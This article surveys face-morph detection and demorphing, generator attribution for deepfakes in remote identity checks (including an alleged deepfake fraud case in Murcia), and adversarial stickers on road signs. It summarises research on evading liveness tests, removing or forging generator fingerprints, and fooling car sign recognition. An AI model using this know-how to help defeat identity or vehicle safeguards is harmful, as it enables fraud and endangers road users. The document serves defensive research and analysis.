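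Morph detection software works well on morphs made with a tool represented in its training data. Ngan and Grother found that accuracy is "often very poor" on morphs from other tools. The software has learned to detect the flaws that one tool leaves, and another tool leaves different ones. Classifiers of adversarial perturbations have the same difficulty with new attacks. An applicant can also remove many of these flaws by retouching the morph, or by printing and scanning it.

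Researchers at the University of Ljubljana tried to avoid this dependence on particular tools by training a detector, SelfMAD, on imitations of the traces that morphing leaves, without producing any morphs. SelfMAD was better at detecting unfamiliar morphs. But in May 2026, Ngan still listed new kinds of morph as a challenge for single-image detection.

Differential detection compares the suspect photograph with a trusted one, such as the picture an automated gate takes of the traveller, and relies mainly on identity. A morph made with any tool has to resemble two people, so it usually resembles each of them less than a genuine photograph would. The accuracy of differential detection is therefore more consistent across morphing tools.

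Jin, Nishigaki and Ohki (2026), in *Face Re-morphing*, use this property in an unusual way. Their software blends the document photograph *D* with the live photograph *L* to make a new image *R*, and then calculates

Δ*s* = cos(*L*, *R*) − cos(*D*, *L*),

where cos is the similarity between two embeddings. If *D* is genuine, the blend combines two pictures of one person and the similarity should hardly change. If *D* is a morph, the blend contains more of the live person than *D* did, so the similarity should rise.

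In a simplified model, embeddings are directions, two unrelated people are 90° apart, and their morph lies halfway between them, 45° from each. Blending the morph with the live photograph halves the angle between them to 22.5° and raises their similarity from 0.71 to 0.92. For a genuine photograph 20° from the live one, blending raises the similarity only from 0.94 to 0.98.

However, a genuine photograph that ageing had moved to 45° would produce the same rise as the morph. In this simple geometry, Δ*s* depends only on the original angle, so it is no more informative than comparing *D* with *L* directly. Any advantage must come from how real faces and morphing software depart from the geometry. Jin and colleagues report favourable results against existing methods on one standard set of morphs, so there may be some advantage.

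They also tested the method separately with live photographs of the accomplice, who appears at the passport office, and of the criminal, who appears at the border. The distinction matters because an attacker can give the accomplice a larger share of the morph to get it past the clerk. The criminal then resembles the passport photograph less, which should make the morph easier to detect at the border.

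NIST's *FATE MORPH* is the main independent evaluation, and it uses morphs that developers have never seen. It compares the algorithms' miss rates at a false alarm rate of 0.3%. Its latest new algorithm was added in January 2026. By October 2025, the best algorithms were approaching 2% for both misses and false alarms on low-quality morphs, a level experts considered good enough for operational use.

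Ngan gave a less favorable example in May 2026, in which one of the leading differential algorithms would catch roughly 72% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. Ngan thought the best systems were very close to being useful in practice, and suggested that agencies first run them behind the scenes and investigate the flagged cases afterwards.

### False alarms when morphs are rare

A cautious start makes sense because most alarms would be false, as in the earlier border gate example. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 passport photograph in 10,000 is a morph. In a million photographs, the detector in Ngan's example would catch 72 of the 100 morphs and raise 9,999 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 140 would be real.

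In general, if *π* is the share of photographs that are morphs, *d* the share of morphs that the detector catches and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

When morphs are this rare, *f* matters far more than *d*. Catching every morph at the same false alarm rate would improve the result only to 1 in 101. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% while still catching 72 morphs would improve it to 1 in 15. In practice, a stricter threshold would miss more morphs, so the last column of the table assumes the detector catches only half as many.

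| False alarm rate | False alarms per million photographs | Real alarms if it catches 72 morphs | Real alarms if it catches 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 279 |
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 1 in 43 | 1 in 84 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 29 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2 in 5 | 1 in 4 |

Halving the catch rate to reduce false alarms tenfold would make each alarm almost five times as likely to be real, but it would let 64 of the 100 morphs through. Ngan and Grother advise agencies to base this choice on their estimate of the risk and on how many cases their staff can investigate. A passport office might set the threshold so that its review team can handle the daily alarms. An agency that enrols people remotely might accept many more false alarms, because it can ask flagged applicants to come in person.

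An agency can also test fewer photographs. Ngan and Grother suggest that a gate could skip the test for passports from countries where officials take the photograph. If that exempted half of the genuine passports and none of the morphed ones, false alarms would fall by half and the detector would catch as many morphs as before. About 1 alarm in 70 would then come from a morphed photograph.

### Reconstructing the faces in a morph

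Detection can tell an agency that a photograph is probably a morph, but the agency may also want to know whose faces are in it. Demorphing tries to reconstruct them. It is easier with a trusted photograph of one contributor, because the investigator can remove that person from the blend. Rearranging the formula for a simple morph gives

*A* = (*M* − *αC*) / (1 − *α*).

If both faces contribute equally, this becomes *A* = 2*M* − *C*. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni published an early method of this kind in 2018. The method can also detect morphs. Removing the live traveller's face from the passport photograph should leave the same person's face if the photograph is genuine and someone else's if it is a morph.

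The investigator has a new photograph of the criminal, not the one used in the morph, so any difference in expression or lighting between the two carries over into the reconstruction. The formula leaves this difference unchanged when the two faces have equal shares, but multiplies it by 2.3 when the criminal's share is 70%. The investigator also does not know *α*, so some methods try several values.

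Recent methods separate the faces in a generative model's compressed description of the image, where differences in lighting should matter less. *StyleDemorpher*, by Ismayilov, Spreeuwers and Batskos, uses the internal representation of the face generator StyleGAN2, with a network trained to preserve identity when it converts a photograph into that form. *SFDemorpher* (Ismayilov and Spreeuwers, 2026) is meant to handle the variety of morphs an agency would meet in practice. Its training data includes synthetic and real faces, and genuine photographs as well as morphs. Genuine photographs matter because nearly all travellers have one in their passport, and a demorpher that produced a stranger's face from them would cause constant false alarms.

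Without a trusted photograph, recovering the two faces from a morph has no unique answer. Infinitely many pairs of faces would produce roughly the same morph, including two copies of the morph itself. Early systems often returned those two copies, which are useless. A modern system has to learn which pairs of faces are plausible, so its output depends on both the morph and the faces it was trained on.

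It therefore matters a great deal whether the people in the test morphs also appeared in training. *Facial Demorphing via Identity Preserving Image Decomposition* (Shukla and Ross, 2024) uses one network to split a morph into three unrecognisable components and another to recombine them into two faces. Shukla and Ross divided their data by morph, not by person. In AMSL, a standard set of morphs of 102 people, the training morphs came from 92 of them and the test morphs from 90, so at least 80 people were in both. A system tested this way may partly be reproducing faces from its training data.

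The same researchers' later methods avoid this. The researchers trained these methods on 15,000 morphs of synthetic faces and tested them on morphs of real people. *diffDeMorph* (Shukla and Ross, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an image. The model produces both faces together and uses the morph at every step, which makes it less likely to produce the same face twice. *Facial Demorphing from a Single Morph Using a Latent Conditional GAN* (Shukla and Ross, 2025) works on a compressed version of the image, so that a network can ignore the background and the flaws left by particular tools. Given a genuine photograph, this system correctly returned the same person twice.

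Their 2026 method uses diffusion again, now guided by a language model that can interpret images. The diffusion model receives the language model's internal representations of the face in the morph. Using a written description instead made the results much worse, presumably because words leave out the fine detail that distinguishes one person from another.

Shukla and Ross count a reconstruction as correct if face recognition software matches it to the contributor's photograph. The result depends on the software's threshold, which they give as a false match rate (the share of pairs of different people that the software accepts as the same person). Earlier studies used a fixed threshold with a false match rate above 10%, so even a poor reconstruction could count as a success. The table gives scores from two face recognition programs, ArcFace and AdaFace, for test faces not used in training.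 The 2024 figures come from a later retest.

| Method | False match rate | Five sets of morphs, ArcFace | Five sets, AdaFace | StyleGAN morphs, ArcFace / AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition (2024) | above 10% | 26–41% | 0–4% | 16% / 0% |
| diffDeMorph (2025) | above 10% | 99–100% | 40–66% | 96% / 67% |
| Latent GAN (2025) | 0.1% | 95–99% | 91–99% | 2% / 5% |
| Language-model guidance (2026) | 0.1% | 95–99% | 95–99% | 9% / 5% |

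The two methods scored at a false match rate of 0.1% perform impressively on five of the six sets, and results improved fairly little from 2025 to 2026. diffDeMorph's near-perfect ArcFace scores are less convincing because AdaFace recognised far fewer of the same reconstructions.

The failure on StyleGAN morphs is less alarming than it looks because those morphs contained little of either person to recover. Their average similarity to each contributor was only about 0.2, so they would probably also be worse at getting two people through a border on the same passport.

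These are still favourable conditions. All the test morphs came from photographs of the same 102 people, and the software compared each reconstruction with the photograph used to make the morph. Police would have to use another photograph of the suspect, perhaps years older. Shukla and Ross also report no tests on printed and scanned morphs. In *Metric for Evaluating Performance of Reference-Free Demorphing Methods*, Shukla and Ross (2025) point out that researchers have not agreed on how to score demorphing. NIST has added a demorphing track to its evaluation, which should provide a more independent comparison.

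### A reconstructed face as a lead or as evidence

Demorphing could help more at the passport office than at the border. At the border, the criminal is standing in front of the officer and the passport contains the accomplice's name, whereas at the passport office the accomplice has applied and the criminal is unknown. If the office holds an earlier photograph of the accomplice, investigators can remove that face from the morph and try to recover the criminal's. At the iMARS workshop, Luuk Spreeuwers of the University of Twente described reconstructing the criminal's face as one aim of forensic work on morphs. Demorphing without a reference is for cases where the investigator has no trusted photograph of either person, such as when a morph is found on a seized computer.

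The next step is to search a database for the reconstructed face. Shukla and Ross simulated this by adding 10,000 other faces to photographs of the 102 contributors. The 2026 method ranked a true contributor first in 94.7% of searches, averaged over the six sets. On StyleGAN morphs the figure was 68.5%, so almost a third of those searches ranked someone first who had not contributed to the morph.

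A real search would be harder. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a face compared with a million unrelated people would match about 1,000 of them by chance. The right person was always in the database in the experiment, but a real criminal may be missing from it, in which case the best match would be an innocent person.

That person could face questioning, surveillance or a refused visa because of a face that a model partly invented. An investigator might also take the strong resemblance as confirmation, although the search selected the person for that resemblance. For the same reason, an officer's later judgement that the two pictures look alike does not confirm the match. Confirmation has to come from evidence independent of the reconstruction, such as fingerprints, contacts with the accomplice or travel records.

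Investigators can therefore reasonably use a reconstructed face as a lead, provided they treat everyone on the list as a candidate and record how they produced it. The face is poor evidence of identity, even if a court admits it. Shukla and Ross acknowledge that their constraints do not guarantee a unique pair of faces.

The reconstructed picture is also inaccurate. The 2026 method scores about 18 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, which corresponds to a typical error of around 31 brightness levels on a scale of 255. Face recognition software can tolerate that error, but an officer should not rely on a mole or a scar in the reconstruction.

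### Investigating a flagged photograph

Ngan and Grother recommend steps that mostly rely on real photographs and documents. When differential software raises an alarm at the border, they advise sending the traveller to a second inspection. An officer there looks for traces of blending, then compares lasting features such as scars, moles and the shape of the ears. A mole that appears only on the face or only in the photograph may indicate a morph, but it is not conclusive, because the traveller may have covered a mole with make-up or had it removed.

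The officer also takes a new, high-quality photograph. Call the passport photograph *M*, the gate's picture *X* and the new one *Y*. Face recognition software then compares all three pairs. The investigator should expect

*S*(*M*, *X*) < *S*(*M*, *Y*) < *S*(*X*, *Y*),

where *S* is the similarity score. The new photograph is better than the gate's, and *X* and *Y* show the same person on the same day. The suspicious result is a score for *M* and *Y* well below what is normal for one person, in a passport issued recently. If the passport is nearly ten years old, ageing could be the reason. Injury and plastic surgery can have the same effect.

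Running the differential detector again on *M* and *Y* also helps. If its errors were independent of those in the first test, it would flag 52 of the 72 morphs and 100 of the 9,999 honest travellers, so about one in three of the remaining alarms would be real. But both tests use the same passport photograph, so a traveller who has aged a lot may well be flagged both times.

Fingerprints are a stronger check where the passport contains them, as EU passports do. However good the morph is, the criminal's fingerprints will not match the accomplice's. A mismatch does not prove morphing, since a lookalike using the holder's passport would also fail, but it gives the officer good reason to stop the traveller.

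Passport office staff may have only the submitted file. Its metadata can include the date, the camera and sometimes the name of a morphing program. That name would identify part of the toolchain, but a careful attacker would delete the metadata.

For a renewal, the office can compare the photograph with the applicant's earlier ones and search the whole database. A genuine photograph should match the applicant's earlier pictures with very high scores, while a morph should score lower and may match two different people. When the search works, it is much better than demorphing because it gives the investigator the names and real photographs of both contributors. Twins and other close relatives could produce a similar result, so someone still has to check the matches.

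If the suspicion remains, Ngan and Grother advise the office to reject the application, keep the documents and photographs as evidence of possible fraud, and ask for a new photograph from a trusted source. Because only 1 alarm in 140 is real, an office that did this after every alarm would mostly reject honest people. Their advice to combine several checks before escalating is therefore essential, since falsely accusing someone of fraud, unlike asking them to come in for another photograph, is not a tolerable mistake.

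### Taking the photograph under supervision

An office can avoid most of this work by taking the photograph itself. If an official watches the applicant being photographed and the picture goes straight to the issuing agency, the accomplice cannot submit a morph. Busch listed Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Hungary as countries that already did this in 2023. Finland was working on an alternative, in which photo studios digitally sign their pictures and send them directly to the passport office.

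Germany has since installed a state-owned company's capture devices at around 5,500 locations. In August 2025, about half of the photographs in the country's new system were taken on site. The rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud, and their security depends on who took them and how they reached the office.

Supervising the photography costs money and may require applicants to travel far. Ngan and Grother suggest using certified photographers at post offices or town halls to shorten the journey. Unattended booths are cheaper, but an applicant could hold a screen showing a morph in front of the camera, so the booth has to detect such tricks. A phone app needs protection against injected images as well.

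Despite these drawbacks, supervised capture is a better remedy than detection, because it works against new morphing tools and casts no suspicion on honest travellers. Its main weakness is that it takes effect slowly. Many passports are valid for ten years, and those issued with morphed photographs just before a country changes its rules can remain in use until they expire. Border officers will also still see passports from countries that let applicants supply their own photographs.

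## Synthetic faces and voices in remote identity checks

A remote identity check lets someone open a bank account or obtain a digital signature without visiting an office. The applicant usually photographs an identity document, then records a selfie or joins a video call. Software, sometimes with the help of a human agent, compares the portrait on the document with the face on camera. It also runs a liveness test to check that a living person is present, for example by asking the applicant to blink or turn their head. On the telephone, a bank may compare the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer.

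A fraudster can get a synthetic face or voice into the check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the real camera or microphone records the fake, which may be a mask, a printed photograph or a video playing on a screen. In an injection attack, the fraudster sends the identity service prepared media in place of the feed from the camera or microphone. The fake only has to resemble the person on the document, whereas a morphed passport photograph has to resemble two people.

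A face on a screen may show glare or the screen's pixel grid. An injected face shows neither, so a liveness test that looks for paper and screens will miss it. But it is probably easier to trace to the software that made it, because it has not passed through a second camera, which would blur the faint traces the software left. The device may also supply evidence outside the image, such as the name of a camera that no manufacturer sells.

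### The Murcia case

In August 2026, Spain's national police announced the arrest of a man who had allegedly tried 38 times to pass as 30 different people. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes the target as a security company that issues digital certificates, which people in Spain use to sign documents with legal effect. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) places the arrest in Murcia. Police say he changed his face with deepfake software during live video calls and lit forged documents with a custom rig to imitate the security features of real ones.

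The software failed for a moment and his real face appeared on camera. The newsletter This Week in Fintech concluded that blink and head-turn tests were designed to catch printed photographs and work poorly against a hijacked camera feed. A live face swap can blink and turn on request because it follows the movements of the person behind it.

The investigation was still difficult. According to SC Media, the suspect hid his connections behind VPNs and used more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, many of them registered under stolen identities. An investigator trying to link the 38 attempts would have found mostly different names, phone numbers and network addresses. The face-changing software may have been one of the few things the attempts had in common.

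AI impersonation also succeeds where there is no formal identity check. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports US charges against three people over frauds that allegedly cost companies nearly $130 million. Such cases indicate how much money is at stake, but they are weak evidence of how often fraudsters defeat checks like the Spanish one.

### The value of naming the generator

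Most software for these checks only labels its input real or fake. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Attribution as Retrieval* that this label gives an investigator no further forensic information. Knowing which generator made a fake would help a fraud team in several ways, and the most valuable is probably linking separate attempts.

The rarer the tool, the stronger the link. Suppose each offender always uses the same tool, and two attempts under different names carry traces of one tool. If one person made both attempts, the tools were certain to match. If two unrelated people made them, the probability of a match was *q*, the share of all fraudulent attempts that use that tool. The match therefore multiplies the odds of a common offender by 1/*q*.

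If the odds of a campaign were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, a match on a tool with a 40% share, such as popular free software, raises them only to 1 to 400. A match on a tool with a 1% share, such as a privately modified one, raises them to 1 to 10, and a shared telephone or bank account could then be enough to confirm a campaign.

Mistakes by the attribution software weaken the link. The problem is worse for a rare tool, because most of the attempts attributed to it may be mislabeled, just as most morph alarms are false.

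Knowing the tool's name also helps engineers decide what to test. As with morphs, detectors do best on fakes from tools they were trained on, so a firm that learns which tool is behind a wave of attempts can generate examples with it, measure how many its detector misses and retrain the detector. The firm can also warn others about the tool without sending them anyone's face.

### How a classifier recognises a generator

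An image generator turns numbers into a picture through many layers of arithmetic, which leave faint regularities among neighbouring pixels. These regularities recur whatever the subject of the image, much like the noise pattern of a camera's sensor, and researchers call them the generator's fingerprint. *Attributing Fake Images to GANs* (2018) was an early study in which a network learned fingerprints from examples instead of relying on hand-designed features. GANs were then the leading kind of image generator.

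Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, have applied the same idea to dozens of current generators. Their method, Raw-Patch Attribution (RPA), cuts an image into squares of 64 by 64 pixels. A small network gives each square *pᵢ* a score *f*ₖ(*pᵢ*) for every candidate generator *k*, and the software names the generator with the highest weighted total:

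*k̂* = the *k* that maximises Σᵢ *wᵢ*·*f*ₖ(*pᵢ*).

The weights *wᵢ* only correct for squares that overlap at the edges. Small squares give the network little chance to learn what the generator tends to depict, and they provide many votes. In a trial with 20 generators and little training data, a single square gave the right answer in 86.9% of cases and all the squares together in 98.6%. A network that took in the whole image was right in only 51.7%.

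In the main test, 25 generators produced pictures from the same captions, so a picture's subject could not reveal which generator made it. RPA identified the right generator for 98.9% of images, even though about ten of the 25 shared a major component. The best competing method scored 62.0%. On a second collection of images from 27 open and commercial generators, gathered in uncontrolled conditions, RPA scored 95.0% and the best competitor 57.3%.

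Livne and colleagues also examined what the network relies on. It still worked when they removed the coarse shapes from images and kept the fine texture, but its accuracy collapsed when they did the reverse. They then added the fine texture of a generated image to real photographs. The stronger the texture, the more often the network attributed the photograph to that generator. The effect was weaker but persisted when they shuffled the texture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. This is convincing evidence that the network recognises a local texture and not a style. It also means that the network can wrongly attribute a real photograph to a generator if someone adds that generator's texture.

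These percentages are limited evidence about identity fraud for two reasons. One collection used a single configuration per generator and the configurations in the other are unknown, so the fingerprint may partly reflect settings that a fraudster can change. The images were also entirely synthetic, whereas in a face swap only the face comes from the generator. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a face 256 pixels across fills 16 of the 256 squares, so most of the votes would come from squares that show an ordinary room.

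### Generators that the classifier has never seen

A fraudster may use a tool that was released last month or never released. A classifier that can only choose from a fixed list of tools will still name one of them, even if the fraudster's tool isn't on the list. This is called the open-set problem, and attribution software has to solve it before a fraud team can safely rely on the names it gives.

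The simplest remedy is to reject answers that the software gives with low confidence. Livne and colleagues trained RPA on 17 generators and also tested it on images from ten others. It averaged 0.875 on a score that combines naming known generators correctly with rejecting unknown ones, where 1 is perfect. It did worst on modified versions of known generators, which it confidently assigned to the original. A fraud team could tolerate this error when choosing a detector, but it would fail to identify the rare, privately modified tools that are most useful for linking attempts.

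Once someone has identified a new generator, adding it to a trained network is fairly easy. Livne and colleagues refitted only the network's last layer, which took about two minutes. The network then recognised the ten new generators in 85.1% of cases, and its accuracy on the original 17 fell from 95.8% to 93.3%. These refits used hundreds of images per generator. With only ten images from each of nine generators in another collection, it picked the correct generator in about 72% of cases. With one image from each, it did so in about half.

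Investigators may well have only a handful of examples, and Wang and colleagues designed their method for that situation. It compares a suspect image with a register containing a few images from each generator. To suppress the content, it uses only the three lowest of the eight binary digits that encode each colour value. Adding a generator means adding its images to the register. Investigators can also present the closest matches as evidence for their conclusion, which a score alone would not provide. The method is less accurate, however. Under the same conditions as RPA's test with nine generators, it scored 54.0% with ten examples each and 40.4% with one.

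When a firm repeatedly updates its software to recognise new generators, the network tends to forget old ones. *IncreFA* (Qin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that learns generators in order of release. The system stores compact numerical descriptions of earlier images and trains on them again whenever it learns a new generator. It also groups generators by family, so that it can use what successive versions of a model have in common while still telling them apart.

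To prepare for unknown generators, IncreFA mixes the descriptions of images from two known ones,

*z* = *β*·*z*₁ + (1 − *β*)·*z*₂,

with *β* chosen at random between 0 and 1, and learns to be unsure about the result. On a collection of 28 generators released between 2022 and 2025, it flagged 98.93% of images from unseen generators as unfamiliar. That is much better than earlier results would suggest, but in the test of repeated updates only two generators played the part of the unseen ones. A mixture of known generators is also only a guess at what an unknown one will look like.

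Software can sometimes group images made by the same unknown tool without identifying the tool. Livne and colleagues had a program sort images from ten generators it had not seen before, and it formed seven groups, merging only closely related generators. For a fraud team, a label such as "unknown tool 7" could be almost as useful as the tool's name, because it would still link attempts made with that tool.

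It may also be possible to infer how an unknown generator was built and trained. Asnani, Yin, Hassner and Liu, in *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (2021), trained one network to extract a fingerprint from an image and another to infer from it features such as the generator's number of layers and training objective. The fingerprint had to be faint, repetitive and mostly in the fine detail. The researchers collected 100,000 images from 116 generators and got encouraging results on generators left out of training.

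Unlike attribution, this original form of model parsing works even when the generator isn't on a list of known ones. A description such as "a GAN with about this many layers" could guide the choice of detector, but many tools may fit it, so it would rarely link two attempts. Most of the 116 generators also predate the diffusion models now in common use.

### Tracing synthetic speech

Speech software leaves traces too. Many systems have two main parts, an acoustic model that predicts how the words should sound and a vocoder that turns that prediction into a waveform. A new product may combine a familiar vocoder with an unfamiliar acoustic model, and an investigator could then recognise the vocoder alone. The title of *Open-Set Source Tracing as Compositional Factors via Structured Prototypes* (2026) reflects this view of a source as a combination of factors rather than a single label.

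Most public competitions have not tested whether systems can recognise the method used to synthesise a voice, though ADD 2023, an audio deepfake challenge, included a track on this. The 2024 Source Speaker Tracing Challenge focused on speakers rather than software. It used recordings made with voice conversion software, which changes a speaker's voice into someone else's. Six teams had to decide whether two converted recordings came from the same original speaker, according to a review, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026). The top system was trained by contrasting speakers with one another.

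For a bank, identifying the original speaker may be more useful than identifying the voice converter, because different fraudsters can use the same software. If some of the speaker's characteristics survive conversion, the bank could use them to link calls to one person even after that person changes software. This method does not work on speech generated from typed text, because there is no original speaker.

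In the most recent competition, described in *RADAR Challenge 2026* (Luong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), teams had to distinguish real from synthetic speech after compression, resampling, noise and echo. Twenty-two teams completed the evaluation, which used more than 100,000 recordings in six languages and varieties, including Singapore English and Vietnamese. The organisers concluded that robust detection under these conditions remains a challenge. Identifying the generator requires finer distinctions than detecting a fake, so it is unlikely to be more robust.

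### Removing and imitating the traces

An attacker who knows that generators leave fingerprints in their images has reason to remove them or to imitate another generator's. In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) tested how well attribution withstands both attacks. (This is Kai Yao of the University of Edinburgh, not the Yao of the monograph on reverse engineering.) They tested 14 attribution methods on synthetic faces from 12 generators, altering the images too slightly for people to notice. Removal succeeds if the software no longer names the true generator, and forgery succeeds if it names the one the attacker has chosen.

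Removal often succeeded in more than 80% of cases when the attacker knew the attribution method in full, and in more than 50% when the attacker did not. Everyday edits sometimes had the same effect by accident. One method, based on frequency statistics, identified the right generator for 94.9% of untouched faces. Shrinking the image by a tenth and enlarging it again changed the answer for 81% of the faces the method had attributed correctly, and very light JPEG compression did so for 45%. The methods least affected by such edits tended to be inaccurate even on untouched faces. One that was almost unaffected identified the right generator for only 64% of them.

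Forging a trace was harder than removing one, although DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that half of the generators were vulnerable to forgery. Forgery is more dangerous for an investigation because it could lead a firm to blame an innocent provider or treat unrelated attempts as one campaign. Removal can have a similar effect if the software has to choose from a fixed list, because it will select the wrong generator whenever it misses the true one. Yao and Juarez note that these wrong answers typically come with low confidence, so a firm can avoid many of them by allowing the software to return no result when confidence is low.

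In the University of Edinburgh article *Deepfake detection techniques vulnerable to attack study finds*, Juarez warns that "any accountability tool will itself become a target for attack". Yao and Juarez's response, described in *SPRINT* (2025), is to keep part of the tool secret. The investigator uses a secret key to pick 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a small image, with a different selection for each generator. A network then learns to predict those values in images from that generator. It has to condense the image into a short summary first, so it can't simply copy the values.

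For a suspect image *x*, the software calculates the error for each candidate generator *j*,

*eⱼ*(*x*) = (1/32)·Σᵢ (*Rⱼ*(*x*)ᵢ − *xᵢ*)²,

where *i* runs over the secret positions and *Rⱼ*(*x*)ᵢ is the network's prediction, and it names the generator with the smallest error. The network has learned one generator's regularities, so its predictions are worse for images from others. An attacker who knows how the method works but lacks the key can only practise on networks that predict the wrong positions.

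The table compares SPRINT with two of the public methods on the same 12 generators. The attacks in the middle columns use everything public about the method, which for SPRINT excludes the key. The attacks in the last two columns use only a substitute classifier that the attacker trained on images from the same generators.

| Method | Right on untouched images | Removal, method known | Forgery, method known | Removal, substitute | Forgery, substitute |
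|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned classifier | 98.4% | 100% | 99.3% | 89.8% | 6.1% |
| Colour-based comparison | 64.2% | 95.4% | 12.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| SPRINT | 99.17% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% |

Keeping the learned classifier secret seems to protect against forgery more than against removal. Without access to it, attackers could rarely make it output a generator of their choice, but nine times in ten they could still stop it from identifying the right one. So if a firm keeps its attribution software private, a match with a known generator is more trustworthy than no match.

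SPRINT keeps the success rates of both kinds of attack at about 1% or below, a large improvement. It performed almost as well on six versions of a single generator, with 98.83% accuracy. Its protection depends heavily on keeping the 32 positions secret. Removal succeeded in 1.2% of cases when the attacker knew 8 positions, 16% when the attacker knew half of them, and 69% when the attacker knew them all.

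All these attacks used closed sets, where the true generator was always one of the candidates. Yao and Juarez also tested whether SPRINT could confirm a claimed source when the alternatives were unknown to it. It accepted 95% of genuine images and 2.2% of images from closely related versions, but this test included no attempts to deceive it. They recommend SPRINT for auditing a known group of generators that the investigator can query, and consider it less suitable for images from anywhere on the internet. Images made with a fraudster's private face-swapping tool belong to the second group.

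The attackers in these tests also never saw the software's output. An applicant in an identity check learns whether the check succeeded, and the suspect in Murcia allegedly tried 38 times. If attribution influences the decision, repeated attempts could reveal how to evade attribution. A firm can avoid this by running attribution after the decision and telling applicants nothing about the result.

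### Obstacles in real identity checks

Attribution relies on fine texture, which video compression largely discards. A live check may shrink the picture, compress it heavily and reduce its quality again when the connection slows. A version of RPA trained on degraded copies was right for 98.0% of clean images and lost accuracy gradually as blur, compression or resizing increased. But its training never combined two kinds of damage, and the tests used still pictures. Video's many frames could help, though frames from one call share the same damage and so are far from independent evidence. The loss can be worse on a traditional telephone line, which carries almost nothing above 3,400 hertz and so removes any trace at higher frequencies.

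Applicants use their own phones, and a firm has no reference recordings from most phone models. This matters because phone makers now use AI to sharpen photographs and reduce noise, so genuine pictures contain artificial texture too. *Boon or Bane* (2026), a forensic study, notes that these enhancements make sensor noise a less reliable way to trace a picture to its camera, and tests whether investigators could confuse the noise in generated images with a recent phone's. An honest applicant with a new phone could therefore look suspicious because the picture lacks the expected camera noise and contains something like a generator's trace. Attribution software for identity checks would need to be trained on genuine selfies from many phones and to include "real" among its possible answers.

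Investigators also need old recordings. When researchers publish a way to recognise a tool, a firm may want to search the previous year's attempts for it, but may have had to delete them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to biometric data that firms use to identify people, and forbids keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private firms to destroy such data when the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the firm, whichever comes first. In an impersonation, the data may belong to a victim who never dealt with the firm.

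A firm could run attribution immediately and keep only the result, but then better software couldn't correct it later. It could also keep numerical descriptions instead of pictures, as IncreFA does to save memory and prevent leaks. But a description detailed enough to identify a generator might also help to identify a face, so the law may still apply to it. In the shuffling experiment with RPA, some of the fingerprint survived in tiny, rearranged blocks. A firm might therefore be able to store scrambled texture that reveals little about the person, although the trace was weaker in that form and would already have been through video compression.

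Current standards concentrate on keeping fakes out. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, finalized in 2025, require remote identity services to have technical controls, such as detection of virtual cameras and emulated phones, that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the media. The guidelines also cover analyzing submitted media for signs of forgery. They do not require a service to identify the tool that made a fake.

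The European specification CEN/TS 18099 sets out how laboratories should test defences against injected biometric data, and has become the starting point for an international standard, ISO/IEC 25456. Vendors already advertise results under the European specification. InsiderPH's *iProov sets benchmark in fight vs AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that the London company iProov obtained certification at its High level. Such a certificate is evidence that a product resisted the attacks a laboratory tried on it. A buyer who also wants to trace the attacks that get through would have to ask separately whether the product records device details, keeps the feed at its original quality and can provide both to an investigator.

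## Altered road signs and patches seen by a car's camera

A car reads road signs with its camera because its other sensors cannot make out what is printed on them. Someone can therefore mislead the car by placing a printed pattern where the camera will see it, without access to the car's software. The pattern may make the car miss a real sign, misread it, or detect one that isn't there.

### From a stickered stop sign to commercial cars

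DARPA's example of a stop sign read as a 45 mph speed limit closely matches an experiment by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. The stickers made the target model give the wrong answer they had chosen in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a car driving towards the sign.

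The researchers had trained that model themselves and had full access to it when they designed the stickers. The model also received only the cropped sign, so it did not have to find the sign in a street scene. Models like this are still vulnerable. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a small retest on a real 35 mph sign, in which four ordinary models read the stickered sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. After training designed to make them more robust, they read it correctly in 12 of 16.

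A commercial car is a harder target because its software is secret. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on such a system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested how widely such attacks succeed. They used four of these five cars: the 2023 models of the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the manufacturers not to disclose which four.

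The team reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They computed each attack against two public models and put the results on stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a car park. One car recognised both kinds of sign and the other three recognised only one, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model. The team tried each combination three times.

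The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, both involving the stop sign and the same car, and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested transfer to academic models. The cars drove at 5 mph, which gave them far more time to recognize each sign than they would have in traffic, so the attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds.

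### How a car's memory of signs changes the result

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that many cars are built to store the signs they detect. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars keep a sign in memory until they pass its position, however long that takes.

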